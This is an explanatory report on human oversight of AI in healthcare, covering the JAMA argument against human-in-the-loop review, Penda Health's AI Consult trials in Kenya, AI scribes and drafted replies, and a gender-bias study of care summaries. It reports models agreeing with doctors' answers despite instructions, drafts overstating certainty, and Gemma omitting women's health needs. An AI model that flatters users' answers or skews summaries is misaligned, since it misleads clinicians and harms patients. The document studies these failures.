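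1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving rapidly while reliance on AI threatens physicians' skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
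4. Therefore, keeping a human in the loop to correct the AI's errors is likely to make its performance worse.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030.

Two of the four have financial interests in the question. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Curai treats patients online with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, so its business now includes the kind of supervision that, according to the article, is expected to become harmful. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad replies to critics of these interests that most JAMA essays come from people who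 profit from what they recommend. The interests are still relevant, but the premises can be checked regardless of anyone's motives.

There is good evidence that AI can diagnose more accurately than doctors, at least from a written record. In studies listed by Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors would normally use for such cases. A study in Science by Brodeur and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, offers a fairer comparison. Using triage notes from 76 real emergency cases, OpenAI's o1-preview model reached the exact diagnosis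 or a very close one 67% of the time, against 55% and 50% for two attending doctors. All of these models are older than the ones doctors can use now, so the gap has probably grown.

Only half of the second premise is well supported. AI is certainly improving, but the evidence that doctors lose skills by using it comes largely from the Polish colonoscopy study, and later work in Norway and Japan did not find the same decline.

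The argument depends most on its third premise, and the evidence for that premise is less direct. Its main support is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when humans alone did better than AI, but when AI alone did better, adding a human made performance significantly worse than using the AI alone. MIT Sloan, whose researchers carried out the analysis, adds that combinations also did well at creating content. In medicine, the JAMA article cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone. Together with Everett and colleagues' result, this supports the weaker claim that a checker may add little or no accuracy once the AI is better. The review's finding does not show that the teams did worse than AI alone.

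The difference matters because reviewers can fail either by accepting wrong advice or by overruling right advice. A doctor with complete automation bias accepts everything, so the results are the same as if the AI had worked alone. Her time is wasted, but patients are no worse off than with unsupervised AI. To make care worse, she has to overrule right answers more often than she corrects wrong ones. Emanuel and his co-authors offer a reason to expect this, called algorithm aversion. People tend to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it.

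Their comparison with chess supports their argument less than it first appears to. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. If the teams were ahead until shortly before 2017, people went on improving the computer's play for years after they could no longer beat it. Doctors could likewise improve an AI's decisions for a time after it surpasses them, though nobody knows for how long.

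### What physicians reply

Critics most often object that the evidence comes mostly from simulated cases. In Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, the case already contained the history, the examination and the laboratory results, so the trial did not test whether anyone could obtain them. An AI working alone would have to get this information from the patient. TecnoAndroid mentions a February 2026 study in Nature in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), also objects that many of the cited studies were not blinded and that some do not support the thesis. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four years.

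This objection is strong against replacing doctors today but weaker against the forecast. Even Robert Wachter, the University of California physician whose book the JAMA article criticises, expects AI to learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem. Wachter writes in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that the remaining disagreement is about what else physicians do for patients and how long patients will value it. His examples include breaking the news of a poor prognosis and guiding a patient towards the choice that suits them. He compares physicians to doormen, who still have jobs in buildings with automatic doors because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints.

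Prasad answers that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week on long conversations about the end of life, and that a nurse or palliative care doctor could have many of them. This seems right but incomplete. Patients may well need a person with them, but it doesn't follow that this person should be a physician who approves the AI's diagnosis.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes a different objection, drawn from decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals have often improved on a measure without patients doing any better. Diagnostic accuracy and adherence to guidelines are measures of this kind, and they leave out trust, communication and unintended harm. In a Kenyan trial that Ranji cites, AI support improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. But if the studies can't show that AI alone gives patients better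 care, most of them can't show it for doctors working with AI either.

The AMA defends the physician's authority more directly. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes a framework that the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. According to the framework, individual tasks will change, but physicians will keep responsibilities such as human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology. Whyte told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine.

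This doesn't address Emanuel's argument. The claims Axios reports are about what physicians are for, and none of them shows that physicians correct more AI errors than they introduce. The AMA also has its own interest in the matter, since it represents the people whose authority is in question. But the framework does describe work that an error rate can't capture, such as weighing a patient's values and taking responsibility for the decision. A hospital could keep a physician for this work while no longer asking her to approve every diagnosis. Existing arrangements make that difficult, since payment systems have no category for care without a clinician and liability rules assume a supervising human, as epocrates notes.

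### When a reviewer can improve on a better AI

The third premise of the JAMA argument is about averages. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI on average can still improve its results if she knows when to overrule it. Whether she does depends on the cases in which one of them, working alone, would be right and the other wrong.

Let *a* be the share of all cases in which only the AI is right, and *b* the share in which only the doctor is right. After seeing the AI's answer, the doctor settles a share *p* of these disagreements correctly, and for simplicity *p* is the same for both kinds. She then corrects *pb* errors and spoils (1 − *p*)*a* correct answers. As with the general error formula, review helps only if she corrects more than she spoils, which means

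*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The right-hand side is also the share of disagreements she would settle correctly by always siding with the AI. She is therefore useful only if she settles a larger share correctly.

The first two rows below use Everett and colleagues' average scores as if they were shares of correct diagnoses. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Per 1,000 cases | Only the AI is right | Only the doctor is right | Disagreements the doctor must settle correctly |
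|---|---|---|---|
| AI 87% right, doctor 75%, unrelated errors | about 218 | about 98 | more than 69% |
| The same, but the doctor gets only 30% of the AI's errors right | 159 | 39 | more than 80% |
| AI 98% right, doctor 75%, unrelated errors | 245 | 15 | more than 94% |

Whether a doctor improves on the AI's answers depends on how accurate the AI is and how much their errors overlap. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, she can correct few of the AI's mistakes but still has many chances to overrule it when it is right. If their errors are unrelated, she can correct more, but when the AI is very accurate, even a few wrong changes can outweigh her corrections. So Emanuel and his co-authors are probably right about tasks where AI becomes nearly perfect and the doctor has only the same text to go on.

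A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that AI and humans make different mistakes, and that combining human expertise with AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. This shows that human opinions can contain useful information the AI lacks, but not that one hurried doctor, looking at the AI's answer, will pick the right cases to overrule.

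Written-case trials may also understate what a reviewer can contribute, because they give the doctor and the AI identical information. At the bedside, a doctor may notice that the patient is much sicker than the notes suggest. Such observations increase the number of cases in which only she is right and give her a good reason to overrule the AI in them. Her advantage would shrink if the AI could examine the patient too, or if she reviewed its output without seeing the patient.

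### Whether better design reduces the loss

AI tools could require doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but the evidence for this design is mixed. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Yet in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

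These findings are compatible because Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and a doctor who scores 75% unaided will usually do better by following an AI that scores 87%. The same deference would lower her score on cases the AI got wrong. Showing the AI's advice first may therefore give the best average result while making the doctor worse at catching rare errors. No trial here uses planted errors to compare showing the advice first with showing it second.

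Putting the AI second also had a drawback, because the model tended to copy the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that when the AI had received the doctor's answer, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the model was instructed to disregard that answer. The figure was 3% when the AI hadn't received the answer. Language models often agree with users, partly because their training rewards responses that people like. Such agreement could reassure a doctor who is wrong.

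A simple remedy would be to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and to hide the result until she has recorded that answer. The safety net in German breast screening works much like this.

Highlighting doubtful advice also seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain was about half the loss in the earlier Pakistani trial, though the model and the physicians were different. The physicians saw both cues together, so it is unclear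 which one helped.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. In 38 of the 53 studies that Strong and colleagues found on explanations or displays of uncertainty, these features improved understanding or accuracy, but in 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI. Training alone doesn't solve the problem either, since the 44 physicians in Pakistan had already had 20 hours of it.

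Planted errors would tend to hide a weakness in the traffic light. Its rating came from three other language models, so one set of AI systems was checking another, and the doctor decided when they disagreed. Other models can presumably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than a mistake they are all prone to make. When all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green, and the doctor will have less reason than before to look closely.

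## AI that checks the clinician in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work, whereas in the written-case trials doctors judged the AI's advice. Penda's clinicians see patients as usual while a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, reads their notes and alerts them to possible mistakes.

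Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often without a senior colleague to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

### How AI Consult works

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that clinicians who felt confident often didn't ask. Some of them were presumably wrong, and the tool couldn't help them because it gave advice only on request.

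The second version, from January 2025, therefore checks every visit automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician fills in a key part of the record (the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on to another field.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, together with a summary of local guidelines. The answer takes under three seconds on average.
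3. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a safety-critical concern, which she must acknowledge before continuing.
4. She changes her plan or keeps it. If she changes it, the software checks again.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

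Here the clinician's decision stands unless she changes it herself, unlike in a human-in-the-loop set-up. If the tool misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it, and a false alarm only takes up time unless she acts on it. She also commits to a judgement before she sees the alert, as with the safety net in German breast screening. The weakness is that nobody checks the AI during the visit except the clinician whose work it has just flagged.

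The first version provides some evidence on how well clinicians do this. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and judged the advice potentially harmful in 7.8%. Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful advice but on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This looks like automation bias, but inertia may explain part of it. In most of the 37 cases that reviewers rated most serious, the model had failed to correct a problem, for example by endorsing a treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing could then be counted as following harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing something.

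### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the second version, so a visit's group depended on which clinician the patient saw. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't, over about 39,600 visits. (The published total is 39,849, but the paper's two groups add up to 39,579, so the headline figure probably has two digits swapped.)

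To count errors, 108 physicians (29 from Kenya) read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each visit was in. The error rates below are calculated from the relative reductions and the published number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
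| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, but nearly half of visits still had one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but such disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A bigger limitation is that they judged visits from the written record, without seeing the patient.

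### What changed when Penda coached its staff

In the first month, clinicians had training but nobody pressed them to act on alerts. Penda found that 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both in the group that saw the alerts and in the comparison group, where the software ran invisibly. The alerts were therefore changing very little. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes this partly to clinicians not knowing how important red alerts were.

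From March, respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Penda also told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6% to 16%. Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda also fixed slow and unreliable alerts during the first month, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

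Coaching people to clear red alerts is also risky because it rewards agreement with the AI even when the AI is wrong. Physicians' ratings suggest that the colours are a limited guide to errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final signal for diagnosis was red and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors.

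Clinicians also began to trigger fewer alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it held steady in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But the clinicians may also have learned to word their notes in ways that trigger fewer alerts. Testing them with the tool switched off would help to distinguish between these explanations.

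Two patients died during the study, one in each group, and in both cases the software had produced red alerts that might have prevented the death. One was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the software recommended oxygen. The infant's case came early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

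### The 2026 trial

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult 2.0, which again used GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

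The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

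Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the AI group had eight more failures. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the group without the tool.

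The panel also reviewed 2,000 visits for quality. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

Clinicians often did not follow the alerts' recommendations. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel thought their response justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike Penda in 2025, the researchers added no incentives to act on alerts, so the trial may understate what the tool can do with coaching. Many clinicians in the comparison group had presumably also used an earlier version of the tool, and anything they had learned from it would narrow the gap between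 the groups.

### Why fewer recorded errors may not help patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they felt better after eight days. If the tool averted seven treatment errors per 100 visits and one such error in 30 led to treatment failure, it would prevent about two failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a fall of ten per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

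Some benefits would also come too late to be counted. In an example from OpenAI, a clinician recorded only tonsillitis although a blood test showed anaemia, then added the anaemia after an alert. Treating it may help the patient a lot, but not necessarily within 14 days.

Better care can look worse in the short term. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic and rightly don't get one may go to another clinic.

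The tool may improve the notes more than the care. AI Consult and the reviewers both assess the written record, so a fuller note can improve both assessments without changing much for the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different tool in two Nigerian clinics. Health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patients independently and, in the 491 visits with properly randomised labels, judged both plans without knowing which was which.

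The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. The model's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all its suggestions and did barely better than chance at picking the useful ones.

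The result means that ratings of notes are weak evidence of better care, and the trial's improvements in diagnosis and treatment plans were measured by such ratings. It doesn't show that AI Consult's benefits exist only in the notes, because these workers had less training than Kenyan clinical officers and would normally have referred most of the patients to a physician.

### Oversight where doctors are scarce

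Without AI Consult, many clinical officers would realistically get no second opinion. One told Obong'o and colleagues that staff used to walk from room to room to consult a colleague. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that poorer countries can't keep a human continuously available to supervise AI. That objection is weaker here because the clinician is already in the room and the tool needs no extra staff. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without, a difference that matters when patients are queuing. The 2026 trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

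A high error rate also makes an imperfect check more worthwhile. In the formula for review, let *e* now be the clinician's error rate, and suppose that alerts lead her to correct a fifth of her errors. If she makes diagnostic errors in 35% of visits, the tool reduces errors overall as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about 11% of her correct diagnoses. If she erred in only 2% of visits, the limit would be 0.4%. Before they had a language model to test, Korom and Kiptinness argued similarly in *Primary care in Kenya* that decision support has little room to help where most clinicians are specialists.

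The software can't fill every gap in a clinic. In WEMU's example, a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led a clinical officer to listen to the baby's chest, where she heard a sign of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. The alert required a measured heart rate, and the diagnosis required a stethoscope and a specialist to refer him to. Penda's clinics have laboratories, pharmacies and fairly reliable computers. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* describes an AI pilot in four Ugandan districts that ran short of test supplies and had unreliable connections and gaps in supervision.

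With so few senior doctors, retrospective review is probably the best use of their time. They can't attend all of Penda's 1,000-plus daily visits, but they can read a sample of alerts, find the ones that are often wrong and coach clinicians who ignore good ones. Penda did much of this voluntarily in 2025, when it relaxed alerts that required more detailed patient histories than its clinicians could realistically take. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and deployers will monitor such tools continuously unless a regulator requires it.

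## AI-drafted messages and notes that a professional signs

With AI-drafted messages and notes, the software writes the first draft, and a professional corrects and signs it. This reverses the order at Penda, where the clinician writes and the software checks.

One common product drafts replies to messages patients send through an online portal. If a patient writes that her leg is swollen, the software combines her message with parts of her medical record and proposes an answer. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

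The other product is the ambient scribe, which turns a conversation into a clinical note. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a typical US visit in which the patient gives verbal permission, a phone records the conversation, and the software writes up the history, examination and treatment plan, leaving out the small talk. Experts estimate that about a third of providers have access to a scribe.

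### From draft to signature

A doctor can send an AI-drafted reply as it is, edit it or write her own. Once she sends a reply, only the patient can spot a mistake, which is hard for someone who wrote in because they didn't know the answer.

Doctors often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context. Low use shows that doctors don't accept every draft, but it doesn't show whether they reject the right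 ones.

A scribe's note goes through more stages:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The software mishears a drug name or attributes one person's words to another | The clinician, if she remembers the conversation |
| Summary | The software keeps a plan the clinician dropped, turns a suspicion into a diagnosis or omits a symptom | The clinician, if she compares the note with her memory |
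| Review | The clinician skims the note and signs it | The patient, if she reads it on the portal |
| Later use | Other clinicians rely on the note or copy it into new ones | A clinician who asks the patient again |

Mistakes in an AI-drafted summary can be hard to see because the text still reads well. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then changed her mind and chose a wrist brace. The summary recorded the thumb splint as applied, whereas a full transcript would have contained both remarks.

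A clinician's main advantage in reviewing an AI-drafted note is having been in the room. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some had found a spouse's transplant recorded in the patient's history, or a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy that the AI scribe picked up when a nurse came in. These mistakes would be hard to recognise from the note alone.

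But using a scribe may weaken the memory that this check depends on. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, so clinicians who use scribes may recall less about their patients. A doctor who signs 20 notes at the end of the day may then have little besides the draft to rely on.

### Planted errors in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check drafted replies in a 2025 simulation published in npj Digital Medicine. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to common patient questions. Four replies contained significant errors:

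- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Medical Economics reports that at least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and that 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors.

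These figures also imply that, for each faulty draft, at least four of the 20 doctors made edits but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't use edits as proof that a doctor has checked the content. It also can't rely on doctors to report that their checks are failing, because 90% of these doctors trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The study was small, and the patients were invented. Doctors might catch more errors when they know the patient and fewer when their inbox is full. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which is presumably far more than in practice, as in the trials with written cases. The results don't show how many doctors would have missed the same emergencies when writing their own replies. Some probably would have, so the AI may not be responsible for every miss. But the study shows that a doctor's approval is weak evidence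 that a message is safe.

### The quality of scribes' notes

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues, in which 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap reached about 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). In the back pain case, the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026).

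NEJM Clinician adds that two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. These conditions are common in clinics, so the test was reasonable. But the raters scored unedited AI drafts, and the humans wrote their notes for a study, with no patients waiting. The comparison shows how much work the reviewer has to do, but not whether a note that an AI scribe drafts and a doctor corrects is worse than one the doctor writes alone in a hurry.

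In a trial by Lukac and colleagues, two AI scribes improved some measures of burnout among doctors but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). Doctors may therefore have good reasons to like a tool even though its output still needs careful checking.

*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These reviewers did much better than Biro's doctors. One likely reason is that misheard words often look wrong on the page, which makes them easier to notice than missing symptoms. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

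Checking drafts carefully takes time, however. In simulations cited in the same review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 visits a day would spend 90 minutes editing. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that after a year, the heaviest users at five hospitals were saving a little over half an hour of work a day. Doctors can save more time by reading less carefully, and they are more likely to do so if their hospital fills the saved time with extra appointments.

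### What clinicians change

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo and colleagues also compared AI drafts with final notes. They took 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and divided the changes into 713 passages. Some passages count in more than one row.

| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
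| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone or degree of certainty | 7.2% |

Clinicians mostly changed clinical content rather than style. One draft recorded a dose of the epilepsy medicine Keppra as "one pump", and the clinician corrected it to 500 mg. In another case, after a negative test, a clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction.

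Changes to certainty are less common but can matter a great deal, because a later doctor who reads a suspicion as a confirmed diagnosis may stop looking for the real cause. Clinicians often changed "due to" to "likely due to". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) likewise found that, where clinicians replaced text, they added uncertain wording more often than they removed it. In the interviews, one clinician complained that the AI recorded "possibly this" as definite.

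But the number of edits doesn't measure the number of AI errors. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they also edited notes to protect themselves legally, meet billing rules and match their own style. Some clinicians also edit far more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified 28 heavy editors among 207 clinicians, who cut everyday wording about eight times as much as the 175 moderate editors.

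A bigger problem is that edits show only what clinicians notice. Guo and colleagues sampled notes that clinicians had edited and did not check whether the drafts or final versions were correct. Abridge, which makes the scribe that the clinicians they interviewed used, told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after it deploys a model, according to HealthDay. These signals are useful, but if a new version of the model made fewer obvious mistakes and more plausible ones, the number of edits could fall while the notes got worse.

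### Note tools in social work

UK social workers use similar tools to record conversations with older and disabled people and to write up their needs. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) names Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which a government AI team built for local authorities. One tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). Social workers spend only about 20% of their working week face to face with the people they support, so they have good reason to want help with paperwork.

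The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). Most of the social workers were very enthusiastic about the AI tools, but their checks took anywhere from a few minutes to hours per draft. They had caught nonsense around names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. Social workers take full responsibility for the output, although Parker, an associate director of the institute, says nobody knows how much checking it needs or how well the present checks work.

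In eldercare, a manager may use a written record containing such mistakes to decide how urgently someone needs help and how much to provide. The older person may have dementia and be unable to correct a false statement. Parker also warns that a social worker might find a persistent gender bias in summaries harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy.

### The same care records with the gender changed

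Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this kind of bias at the London School of Economics. He took descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in one London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. He then used Meta's Llama 3 model to make a copy of each that changed only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He excluded records in which the change would alter the meaning, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

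This left 617 pairs. Four language models summarised both versions of each at six length settings, which gave 29,616 summaries. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma showed the largest, and its summaries used these terms at different rates:

| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women's versions | Men's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
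| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. Given the same facts about a woman, it wrote that she was independent despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

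The problem was mainly what Gemma left out. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks across all four models. Checking only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the difference.

Rickman did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care, and an in-person visit might correct a misleading first impression. He also tested small models from 2024 on short written records, not recorded conversations. Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. The study shows that two models released in the same year can differ greatly on the same task, so a council can't assume that its own tool is fair, even though Rickman didn't show that any council's tool had this bias.

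### Why a reviewer can't see the pattern

When a social worker reads that Mrs Smith is independent despite her limitations, the description could well be fair, and the social worker has no summary of an otherwise identical Mr Smith to compare it with. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission doesn't look like an error unless the social worker knows that the missing fact mattered.

The average difference is also tiny. Gemma produced 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the men's versions contained about 0.18 more physical health terms per summary, or one extra term in every five or six summaries. A careful social worker might restore a missing diagnosis but would have no reason to connect it with gender. Even after reading hundreds of notes, she couldn't tell whether the model had treated men and women differently, because real men and women have different illnesses and living arrangements.

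To find the pattern, an auditor has to hold everything else constant and compare many pairs of outputs, because language models vary their wording at random and a difference in one pair may be chance. Rickman's method does this, and his code is public. A council could run it on the tool it plans to buy and again after every model update. It would have to test its own tool on its own kind of records. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, although the same model did well on his care records.

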